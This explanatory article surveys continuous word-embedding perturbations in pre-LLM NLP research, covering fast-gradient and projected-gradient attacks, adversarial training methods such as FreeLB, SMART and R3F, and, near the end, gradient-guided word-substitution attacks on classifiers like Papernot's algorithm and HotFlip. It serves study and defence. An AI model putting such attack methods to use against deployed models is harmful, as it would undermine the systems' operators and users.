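# Continuous embedding perturbations in NLP adversarial research before large language models

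## What does it mean to perturb a word embedding?

A continuous embedding perturbation is a small vector added to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that a neural network converts the word into before processing it. Adversarial research in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, studies inputs that make models fail. Before large language models, most of the models under attack were classifiers, neural networks with one narrow job such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or news stories by topic. Researchers in image recognition had already found that they could fool a neural network by adding a faint, carefully computed pattern of numbers to a picture. From 2016 onwards, NLP researchers tried to apply this method to text by perturbing the embeddings, because the words themselves are not numbers.

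### From text to vectors

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words, depending on the model. The full list of tokens a model can handle is its vocabulary. The simplest numerical code for a token is a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors can be very long. Zettlemoyer's lecture slides, *Word Embeddings*, give an example with 500,000 words.

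Embeddings are much shorter than one-hot vectors, and the model learns them from data. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used 128 numbers per word for a dictionary of 10,000 words. The model stores its embeddings in an embedding matrix V, with one column per token. Multiplying V by a one-hot vector z picks out a single column, so a token's embedding is x = Vz. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) writes this for a whole text as X = VZ. In practice, a program skips the multiplication and looks up the column. The rest of the network takes the embeddings as its input.

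A toy vocabulary of four words with two numbers each is enough to show the geometry:

| Token | One-hot vector | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.0, 0.2) |
| fine | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.7, −0.3) |
| dull | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.3) |
| awful | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1.0, −0.1) |

Here the favourable words sit on the right and the unfavourable ones on the left. Real embeddings don't separate them as neatly. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) reports that "bad" was the third-closest word to "good" in a film-review classifier trained without adversarial perturbations. This is probably because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence.

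### Loss and its gradient

A classifier turns the embeddings of a text into a probability for each possible label. Its loss measures how far this output is from the correct label. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope shows how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker runs almost the same calculation but, as Papernot and colleagues explain, takes the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker then keeps the weights fixed and moves the input in the direction that raises the loss.

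Suppose a review whose correct label is "positive" contains the word "good", and the gradient of the loss at the embedding of "good" is g = (−0.8, 0.6). Lowering the first coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.006. These are estimates because the gradient describes the slope at one point, and they become less reliable further from that point.

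### Adversarial examples in images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched numerically for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a label of their choosing. In their best-known figure, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels every altered picture an ostrich. The alterations are hard to see, with an average distortion over 64 images of 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. A classifier still recognised 51% of handwritten digits after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, whereas adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

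That search was expensive, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. They treated the loss near the image as a flat slope and asked which perturbation δ raises it most if no pixel may change by more than a limit ε (epsilon). The answer is

δ = ε · sign(g),

which moves every pixel by exactly ε, upwards where that raises the loss and downwards where it does not. They called this the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits it drove a simple linear classifier to an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network to 89.4%. On a photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and that amount corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

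Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as small changes adding up over many dimensions. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum shifts by 10, although each input changes by only 0.01.

The limit ε is a norm bound, and its meaning depends on how one measures the length of a perturbation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, list the usual measures: the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L0 norm counts how many numbers changed at all. The sign method is the best single step under an L∞ bound if the loss really is a flat slope. Under an L2 bound the best step points straight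 along the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Dividing by it means that ε alone sets the size of the step. This normalised version is the one that Miyato and colleagues took into text. They write it with a minus sign because their g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, which falls as the loss rises.

One long step relies throughout on a slope measured at the start. Projected gradient descent takes several short steps instead. After each one the attacker recomputes the gradient, and if the point has strayed outside the norm bound, pulls it back to the nearest allowed point:

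δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖).

Here α is the step length, gₜ is the gradient at the current point, and Π projects the perturbation back inside the bound. Under an L2 bound, Π shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The method is called projected gradient descent, even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the sign version of projected gradient descent and argued that it is about as strong as an attack based on gradients alone can be. For individual images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the bound, and the runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses. This is evidence rather than proof, since a worse perturbation could exist where gradients do not lead. They then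 trained networks on the perturbed images, which is called adversarial training. Against the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was over 89% on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that projected gradient descent has remained the standard test for defences in image recognition. The one-step method turned out to understate how vulnerable a model is.

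All these methods need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. Wang and colleagues write that such an attacker can either query the model repeatedly while adjusting the input, or train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. The second method can work because, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, an image that fools one network often fools another trained on different data.

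### Why a pixel can move a little and a word cannot

An 8-bit pixel has 256 levels of brightness, and a person cannot tell neighbouring levels apart. If every pixel moves by one level, the result is still a picture, and it still shows the same thing. In images, the norm bound therefore keeps the search close to the original and also stands in for the requirement that a person should notice no difference.

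Words are discrete, so no token lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine". Miyato and colleagues write that the set of one-hot vectors "does not admit infinitesimal perturbation". Replacing a word moves the 1 to another position, and the distance between the old and new vectors is always √2 (about 1.41), so swapping "good" for "fine" is as large a change as swapping it for "awful". Counting altered words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting "not", a single edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

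Changing a text's meaning also invalidates the attack. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a classifier should change its answer when "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", so a changed answer reveals no fault. Readers also notice edits to text more readily than a shift in an image's brightness. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) adds that a spelling or grammar checker may catch the edit before the text reaches the model.

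Word embeddings are vectors of real numbers, so an attacker can change them in small steps and use the gradient of the loss to choose those steps. But almost none of the points in the embedding space correspond to a word. Papernot and colleagues encountered this problem in the first attack of this kind, noting that "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite."

### One step away from "good"

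The toy vocabulary shows what happens. The gradient at "good" is (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, so normalising leaves it as it is. With a norm bound of ε = 0.3 the fast gradient step is

δ = 0.3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.24, 0.18),

and the perturbed embedding is

(1.0, 0.2) + (−0.24, 0.18) = (0.76, 0.38).

The gradient predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.3. The new point, (0.76, 0.38), is not in the table, and no step of up to 0.3 in any direction would reach another word, because the nearest one to "good" is "fine", at a distance of 0.58. The classifier still runs on the new point because the layers after the lookup accept any pair of numbers.

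Projected gradient descent also ends at a point that is not the embedding of any word. With steps of length 0.2, the first step leads to (0.84, 0.32). Suppose the gradient there has changed to (−0.6, 0.8). The second step then leads to (0.72, 0.48), which is 0.40 from "good" and so outside the bound of 0.3. Shrinking the perturbation back to length 0.3 gives roughly (0.79, 0.41).

Someone who can only type text into a system cannot submit a perturbed embedding. Miyato and colleagues accepted this from the start and presented their perturbations only as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defense against attackers.

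### Three answers, 2016 to 2022

A perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real word, and researchers dealt with this in three ways. Some stayed in embedding space and used the perturbations for training, without producing any text. Others used the gradient to choose which real token to swap in, so the result was always something a person could type. Still others gave each position in the text a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, adjusted those probabilities by gradient, and drew real tokens from them at the end.

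The main steps came in this order:

- **April 2016.** Papernot and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier by using gradients to pick replacement words from its dictionary.
- **May 2016.** Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers on perturbed embeddings.
- **December 2017.** Ebrahimi and colleagues published HotFlip, which estimates from a single gradient calculation which character or word to swap.
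- **2019.** Wallace and colleagues searched for "triggers", short strings that cause errors when added to any input. They adapted the token replacement from HotFlip, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020).
- **September 2019.** Zhu and colleagues brought multi-step embedding perturbations to BERT and RoBERTa, then among the strongest language-understanding models. Their training method, FreeLB, is still in use: *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) applied it to a small model, though the team dropped it for a larger one because of the computing cost.
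- **April 2021.** Guo and colleagues introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which optimises a distribution over tokens.
- **March 2022.** *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) returned to single adversarial texts, which it finds by gradient projection, and took GBDA as the attack to beat.

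## How did adversarial training on word embeddings work, and why did it raise accuracy?

At every step, adversarial training on word embeddings computes a perturbation that raises the model's loss on the current texts, adds it to their embeddings, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets the perturbed versions right as well as the originals. This raised accuracy on ordinary sentences, whereas the same kind of training in image recognition usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Most researchers who adopted it for text did so to improve accuracy rather than security.

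### One perturbation for the whole text

Miyato and colleagues worked with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory along. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s and took a single normalised gradient step on it:

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ̂).

Here p(y | s; θ̂) is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ̂, assigns to the correct label y. The bound ε applies to the whole text, and the gradient determines how much of it each word gets, so a word that hardly affects the prediction barely moves. If a text has two words and their parts of the gradient have lengths 4 and 3, the whole gradient has length 5. With ε = 0.3, the first word moves by 0.24 and the second by 0.18.

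Training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the perturbed texts:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | sₙ; θ) − (1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | sₙ + rₙ; θ),

where N is the number of labelled texts. The hat on θ̂ means that the program treats the weights as constants while it computes r. It then holds r fixed, updates θ, and computes a new perturbation for the new weights at the next step.

Training could lower this loss on perturbed texts simply by enlarging the embeddings. Suppose every embedding in the toy vocabulary grows a hundredfold, so that "good" moves from (1.0, 0.2) to (100, 20), and the weights of the next layer shrink by the same factor. The classifier's output on clean text stays the same, but "good" and "fine" are now 58 apart instead of 0.58, so a perturbation of length 0.3 has almost no effect.

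Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by normalising each embedding vₖ before use:

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v).

The mean E(v) and the variance Var(v) are taken over the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. If all the embeddings grow a hundredfold, √Var(v) does too, and the division cancels the change. Normalisation did not itself improve the classifier, whose error rate on film reviews was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

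### Training without labels

The adversarial loss needs the correct label, and most text has none. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato had developed earlier with other colleagues, requires only that the model's output stay the same when the embeddings move a little. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL[p ‖ q] = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

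If a model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, and a perturbation lowers this to 70%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. If the perturbation changes nothing, the divergence is zero. The loss is the average divergence over all N′ texts, labelled and unlabelled:

L(θ) = (1/N′) Σ KL[p(· | sₙ; θ̂) ‖ p(· | sₙ + rₙ; θ)].

The model's own prediction on the clean text takes the place of the label, hence the word "virtual".

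Finding the worst r takes a trick. The divergence is zero at the clean text and cannot go lower, so its gradient there is zero as well and points nowhere. The program therefore starts from a tiny random vector d. Close to the clean text the divergence behaves like a bowl, KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where the matrix H records how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The gradient at d is then approximately Hd, and multiplying by H stretches d most where the curve is steepest. Take a bowl with curvature 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, and start from d = (0.01, 0.01). The gradient is (0.1, 0.01), which already points almost entirely along the steep axis. Repeating the multiplication would bring it closer still, a procedure that mathematicians call the power method. Miyato and colleagues multiply only once and then scale the result to length ε:

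r = ε · g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the divergence at s + d.

### Results on film reviews and other texts

The main test used IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled for training, 50,000 unlabelled and 25,000 for testing. Miyato and colleagues first trained the LSTM to predict the next word on labelled and unlabelled reviews, then trained it to classify. The baseline used the same pretraining and also dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers in the embeddings to zero during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Any gain from adversarial training was therefore in addition to what these two established methods provided.

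| Training method | Test error on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual adversarial together | 6.09% |

The 5.91% roughly equalled the best earlier result, 5.94%, which came from a more complex network that read each review in both directions.

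In the two rows with random noise, which serve as controls, Miyato and colleagues replaced the computed perturbation with a random one and kept the rest of the method the same. Random noise raised accuracy by 0.19 points, compared with 1.18 for adversarial training, and by 0.61 points, compared with 1.48 for virtual adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, which gives about 61,000 dimensions. Typically only about 1/250 of a random vector's length lies along any given direction, so random noise barely raises the loss.

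The gains were smaller on other datasets. Virtual adversarial training reduced the error from 6.24% to 5.54% on reviews of electronic products, from 7.40% to 7.05% on Reuters news stories, and from 0.90% to 0.76% on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia pages in 14 categories. Random noise reduced the DBpedia error to 0.85%.

On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review snippets averaging 20 words, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while plain adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. The training data included only 9,596 labelled snippets, compared with 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on the unlabelled reviews overwhelmed the loss on the labelled ones. The model would then have prioritized keeping its predictions stable under perturbation over making them correct, since even a model that gives every text the same answer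 is stable.

### FreeLB: several steps for pretrained transformers

By 2019 researchers had replaced the LSTM with transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text together. The developers of BERT and RoBERTa pretrained these models on large text collections by having them fill in missing words. Other researchers then fine-tuned them, training them further on labelled examples of one task.

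Projected gradient descent is expensive for a large transformer, because K steps need K forward and backward passes through the network and ordinary training needs one. It is also wasteful, because the standard version trains only on the final perturbation and discards the intermediate ones. Zhu and colleagues observed that the backward pass that yields the gradient for the perturbation can also yield the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Their method, FreeLB (short for "free large-batch"), uses both. For each batch of texts with embeddings X it runs as follows:

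1. Draw a small random perturbation δ₀ and set the running total of weight gradients to zero.
2. Run the model forward and backward on X + δₜ₋₁. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and with respect to the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the running total.
4. Take one step of projected gradient descent from δₜ₋₁ to δₜ.
5. Repeat from the second step until there have been K passes.
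6. Update the weights once, using the running total.

The effect resembles training on a batch K times as large, in which each text appears K times, once for each step taken to increase the loss. An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step instead. Zhu and colleagues objected that this made each perturbation slightly out of date, because FreeAT had computed it for the previous weights.

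Dropout, which RoBERTa uses in fine-tuning, causes a similar problem. It normally draws a new random mask of units to switch off for each forward pass, so each step would attack a slightly different network. FreeLB uses the same mask for all K steps. The RTE task has about 2,500 training examples and requires the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Median accuracy on RTE was 85.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% with FreeLB and fresh masks, and 88.1% with FreeLB and a reused mask.

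Zhu and colleagues dropped embedding normalisation. They used two or three steps and chose a separate bound for most tasks, between 0.15 and 0.6 for the whole text. Their main test was GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks. FreeLB raised the overall test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 comes from an ensemble of seven models for each task, so it does not show how much a single model gains. On GLUE's development data, the median MNLI score of single RoBERTa-large models rose from 90.2% to 90.6%. MNLI also tests whether one sentence follows from another, but it has 393,000 training examples. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical and has 8,500 examples, the score rose from 68.0 to 71.1.

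### SMART: limiting how much the output changes

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two penalties to fine-tuning to reduce overfitting. A pretrained model has hundreds of millions of weights, so fine-tuning it on only a few thousand labelled examples can fit those examples closely and damage what the model had learned before.

The smoothness penalty is close to virtual adversarial training. For each text it looks for the perturbed embedding x̃ within the bound that changes the model's output most:

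R(θ) = (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ)), with no coordinate of x̃ᵢ more than ε from xᵢ.

In classification tasks, ℓ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ · R(θ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The proximal step restrains the update itself. It chooses the new weights by

θₜ₊₁ = argmin [F(θ) + μ · D(θ, θₜ)],

where F is the loss with the smoothness penalty included, and D is the average divergence between the outputs of the new and the old weights on the same clean texts. The smoothness penalty thus compares one model on two inputs, whereas the proximal step compares two versions of the model on one input. In practice Jiang and colleagues compare the new weights with a running average of earlier ones, which changes more slowly.

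SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy on the GLUE development data from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. It raised RoBERTa-large's RTE accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%. A single RoBERTa-large model trained with SMART scored 88.4 on the GLUE test, compared with 89.7 for T5, which has about thirty times as many weights.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the idea in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. Their method, ALUM, applies a virtual adversarial loss during pretraining, before the model has seen any task. Because each adversarial step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, they also trained a BERT model in the standard way for as long as ALUM. On MNLI, BERT scored 84.5%, BERT with the longer training 85.0%, and ALUM 85.8%. RoBERTa-large gained almost nothing from further ordinary pretraining, but ALUM raised its MNLI accuracy from 90.2%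 to 90.9%.

In *TAVAT*, Li and Qiu (2020) made the perturbations specific to each token. FreeLB starts from fresh random noise for every batch, whereas token-aware virtual adversarial training keeps a table with one perturbation per vocabulary entry. It starts from the stored value whenever that token appears and saves the updated value afterwards. It also sets a looser size limit for tokens with larger perturbations. With BERT-base, RTE accuracy was 63.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0% after FreeLB and 74.0% after the token-aware version. On CoNLL-2003, which tests finding names in news text, however, FreeLB scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning (94.9 against 95.2).

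### Why the gains were surprising

When Miyato and colleagues published their results, a gain in ordinary accuracy fitted what researchers then believed about adversarial training. The gain became puzzling once stronger adversarial training in image recognition lowered ordinary accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) puts the usual loss at about 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 15% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Both networks classified every training image correctly, so the adversarially trained one had enough capacity but generalized less well to new images. The paper's explanation is that adversarial training may need more examples to reach the same ordinary accuracy. *Revisiting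 the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) adds that some image features are hard to learn under adversarial training.

Adversarial training can also improve performance outside text. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* set out to raise accuracy on clean images by training on both clean and adversarial images. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, got better performance by perturbing the numerical features of nodes in a network graph. Text classifiers can also gain accuracy without embedding perturbations. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) trained classifiers on texts in which some words had been replaced with other real words, and this raised ordinary accuracy in all but two cases. A variant that took its substitutes from a masked language model tended to lower accuracy.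 The words such a model predicts fit the sentence but can change its meaning, which may have left some training texts with the wrong label.

### Smoother predictions

Most researchers in this line of work explained the gain by smoothness. If a model's output changes little around each training text, a similar new text should get the same answer. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, worked out the simplest case, a straight line y = θx through the origin. Ordinary regression gives the slope

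θ = Σxy / Σx².

A penalty on how much the output changes when x moves by a fixed δ turns this into

θ = Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²).

If Σxy is 10, Σx² is 20 and the δ² terms add up to 5, the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Statisticians call this method ridge regression and have long used it to reduce overfitting, so smoothing and regularisation are the same thing in this small model.

Zhu and colleagues measured smoothness directly for RoBERTa-large. They ran 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent around each development example to find the largest rise in loss that a perturbation of bounded size could cause. They counted only examples that all the compared models classified correctly. The table gives the median rise next to each model's score on the task. MRPC is a paraphrase task with 3,700 training examples.

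| Task | Training | Median largest rise in loss (×10⁻⁴) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Standard | 5.1 | 86.7 |
| RTE | Projected gradient descent | 4.7 | 87.4 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 3.0 | 89.2 |
| CoLA | Standard | 6.1 | 69.9 |
| CoLA | Projected gradient descent | 128.2 | 70.8 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.4 | 71.4 |
| MRPC | Standard | 102 | 91.7 |
| MRPC | Projected gradient descent | 57 | 91.2 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 36 | 91.2 |

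As intended, FreeLB gave the smoothest model on all three tasks. Zhu and colleagues regard the smoothness measurements as consistent with the scores, but only the RTE results fit that reading well. On CoLA, the model trained with projected gradient descent was about twenty times less smooth than the standard model and still scored higher. On MRPC, the standard model was the least smooth and scored best. Smoothness measured in this way therefore does not reliably predict accuracy.

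### Does the direction of the perturbation matter?

If smoothness helps, random noise might produce it too, with less computation. In a linear model whose output is a weighted sum w·x of n numbers, the worst perturbation of length ε produces a squared change in output of ε²‖w‖², while a random one of the same length produces ε²‖w‖²/n on average. Used as penalties, both shrink the weights in the same way and differ only in strength, so a larger coefficient on the random penalty makes up the difference. Neural networks are not linear, so whether noise is enough for them has to be tested by experiment.

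Random noise was not enough for the LSTM, as the control on IMDB showed. Zhang and Yang (2017), in *Word Embedding Perturbation for Sentence Classification*, found a much smaller difference between adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise with convolutional networks on six small datasets. Adversarial perturbations improved every result, but only by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The effect of Gaussian noise ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.3, and it equalled adversarial training on one set of film reviews and slightly beat it on another. Each figure is an average of five or ten runs, and differences this small are weak evidence of which method is better.

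The most important control for pretrained transformers came from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's comparison between the outputs on clean and perturbed embeddings but removes the search for the worst perturbation. It simply adds random noise z:

L(θ) + λ · KLₛ(f(x) ‖ f(x + z)),

where KLₛ is again the divergence in both directions. With RoBERTa-large, the best R3F run equalled SMART's published 91.1% on MNLI and scored 71.2 on CoLA, against 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB. The comparison with FreeLB on CoLA flatters R3F, because Aghajanyan and colleagues reported the best of ten runs and Zhu and colleagues the median of five. On MNLI, however, R3F's median of 91.1% was also above FreeLB's 90.6%. R3F is cheaper as well. By their count, an ordinary training step costs as much as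 three forward passes and an R3F step as much as four, whereas FreeLB and SMART need at least six. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) later used R3F as a baseline and left out FreeLB and SMART on the strength of this comparison.

Like R3F, one random-noise control in the IMDB experiment trained the model to give the same output on clean and noisy embeddings. This control used unlabelled reviews, and its error rate of 6.78% was lower than that of random noise with labels alone. Replacing the random direction with the worst one lowered the error by a further 0.87 points. For RoBERTa, the worst direction had no clear advantage. One possible reason is that a pretrained transformer starts fine-tuning with good representations and mainly needs to keep them.

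Aghajanyan and colleagues make a similar argument about representational collapse, their term for the loss, during fine-tuning, of general information that a model acquired in pretraining. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, froze the model, and trained a linear layer on top of it for each of six other tasks. Standard fine-tuning did worst on all six. SMART preserved more general information, and R3F and its variant R4F preserved even more.

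### Overfitting on small datasets

If the perturbations work mainly as a regulariser, they should help most where labelled data is scarce, and the results broadly fit this. SMART added 7.7 points for BERT-base on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, and 1.1 on MNLI, which has 393,000. Differences between the tasks could explain this, but Li and Qiu found the same pattern within MNLI alone. They fine-tuned BERT on between 2,000 and about 400,000 training pairs, and their method helped more with 2,000 pairs than with the full set. Zhang and Yang saw the same trend on film-review sentences.

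Jiang and colleagues also removed each of SMART's two penalties in turn. On RTE, BERT-base scored 63.5% with neither, 70.8% with only the proximal step, 71.2% with only the smoothness penalty, and 71.2% with both. The proximal step uses no perturbation, so nearly all of the gain on this small dataset was possible without perturbing the embeddings. On MNLI, the smoothness penalty helped more than the proximal step. BERT scored 84.5% with neither, 84.8% with only the proximal step, 85.4% with only the smoothness penalty, and 85.6% with both.

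The large gains on small tasks are also the least certain, because fine-tuning on so little data gives different results from run to run. Aghajanyan and colleagues improved standard RoBERTa-large just by training it for longer and correcting a bias in the optimiser, the program that updates the weights. Its median score rose from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA and from 84.4 to 89.1 on MRPC. Some of the reported advantage of adversarial training may therefore come from comparing it with a weak standard recipe. In *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021) used a single-step perturbation to raise RoBERTa-large's average over seven GLUE tasks from 88.1 to 88.9, although RTE fell slightly. Adding a loss that pulled the model's internal representations of clean and perturbed texts together brought the average to 89.4. With this full method, the gains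 on MRPC, RTE and CoLA were not statistically significant, but the smaller gains on MNLI and two other large tasks were.

Small datasets cannot fully explain the gains. The clearest counterexample is ALUM, which improved on equally long ordinary pretraining with 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia text. Liu and colleagues did not test random noise in place of adversarial perturbations, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from using the worst-case direction or just from training the model to keep its output steady. They suggest that perturbing embeddings may keep the inputs closer to realistic data than perturbing pixels does, but they did not test this, and it is hard to say what "realistic" means for points that correspond to no word.

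### Better-separated embeddings

Adversarial training may also raise accuracy by changing the embeddings themselves. If "good" and "bad" lie close together, a small perturbation can carry one most of the way to the other, and the model can lower its adversarial loss by moving them apart. Miyato and colleagues found this separation in their film-review classifier. Among the nearest neighbours of "good", "bad" fell from third place to 19th after adversarial training and to 21st after virtual adversarial training, but only to sixth with random noise. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from fourth place to 36th.

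The separation therefore accompanied the larger gains in accuracy, but this does not show that it caused them. The same training changed every other weight in the network, and a better classifier may end up with better embeddings. Altinisik and colleagues report a similar association deeper inside transformers. Training on perturbed embeddings raised ordinary accuracy and tied individual units more closely to particular parts of speech.

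Li and Qiu came closer to a causal test. After token-aware training, they added the stored table of perturbations to the embeddings of the original BERT and fine-tuned that model in the ordinary way. Accuracy on RTE rose from 63.5% to 72.0%, compared with 74.0% for the full method. Tables learned on MRPC and CoLA also raised RTE accuracy, to 69.0% and 70.0%. On MRPC itself, the table raised accuracy only from 84.1% to 85.8%, compared with 88.0% for the full method. These results support the idea that better embeddings account for part of the gain. But Li and Qiu did not test random vectors of the same size, which is an important control on a task as unstable as RTE.

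### Weaker perturbations than in images

Perturbation size probably explains much of the contrast with images. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) reports that small perturbations leave ordinary image accuracy fairly stable, while larger ones lower it. In the image experiment where ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, the perturbations were strong enough to cut a standard network's accuracy to 3.5%. Text researchers used much weaker ones. For the typical RTE example in Zhu and colleagues' measurements, the worst perturbation they found raised the standard model's loss by about 0.0005, which lowers the probability of the correct label by about 0.05 percentage points. These figures understate the effect somewhat, because they left out examples that any model got wrong and shrank the perturbation bound wherever their reference model failed.

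SMART's perturbations were smaller still, with a limit of 0.00001 on each coordinate. A 50-token text has 38,400 embedding coordinates in BERT-base, so the whole perturbation could be at most about 0.002 long, compared with FreeLB's 0.15 or more.

Researchers also chose the bound, ε, differently for images and text. In image recognition, it represents how much an attacker may change the input, and a defender has to accept the resulting accuracy. Miyato and colleagues chose ε by accuracy on held-out reviews, and Zhu and colleagues likewise used the settings that worked best for each task. As ε approaches zero, adversarial training becomes ordinary training, so this kind of search can usually avoid a bound that seriously reduces accuracy. Neither team ran the fairer comparison with images, which would fix the bound in advance at a strength that breaks a standard text classifier and then measure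 ordinary accuracy.

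## What happens when a perturbed embedding is turned back into words?

If a perturbation is small, the perturbed embedding is usually still closest to the original word, so turning it back into words leaves the text unchanged. If the perturbation is large enough to change any words, it often changes many at once, and the new words may not fit the sentence or may reverse its meaning. This is a problem for an attacker who can only submit text, but not for adversarial training, which uses the perturbed embeddings directly.

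### Matching signs to a dictionary

In the first attack of this kind, Papernot and colleagues used the gradient to choose a replacement from the dictionary, so they never had to convert a perturbed embedding into a word. They computed the Jacobian of their film-review classifier, a table that lists how fast each output rises with each input number. From it they took only the signs of the slopes for the label the classifier currently gave. The algorithm then runs as follows:

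1. Select a word in the review, with embedding x.
2. Find the dictionary word z for which the signs of x − z best match the signs of the slopes J: w = argmin ‖sign(x − z) − sign(J)‖.
3. Put that word in place of the original.
4. Repeat with other words until the classifier's label changes.

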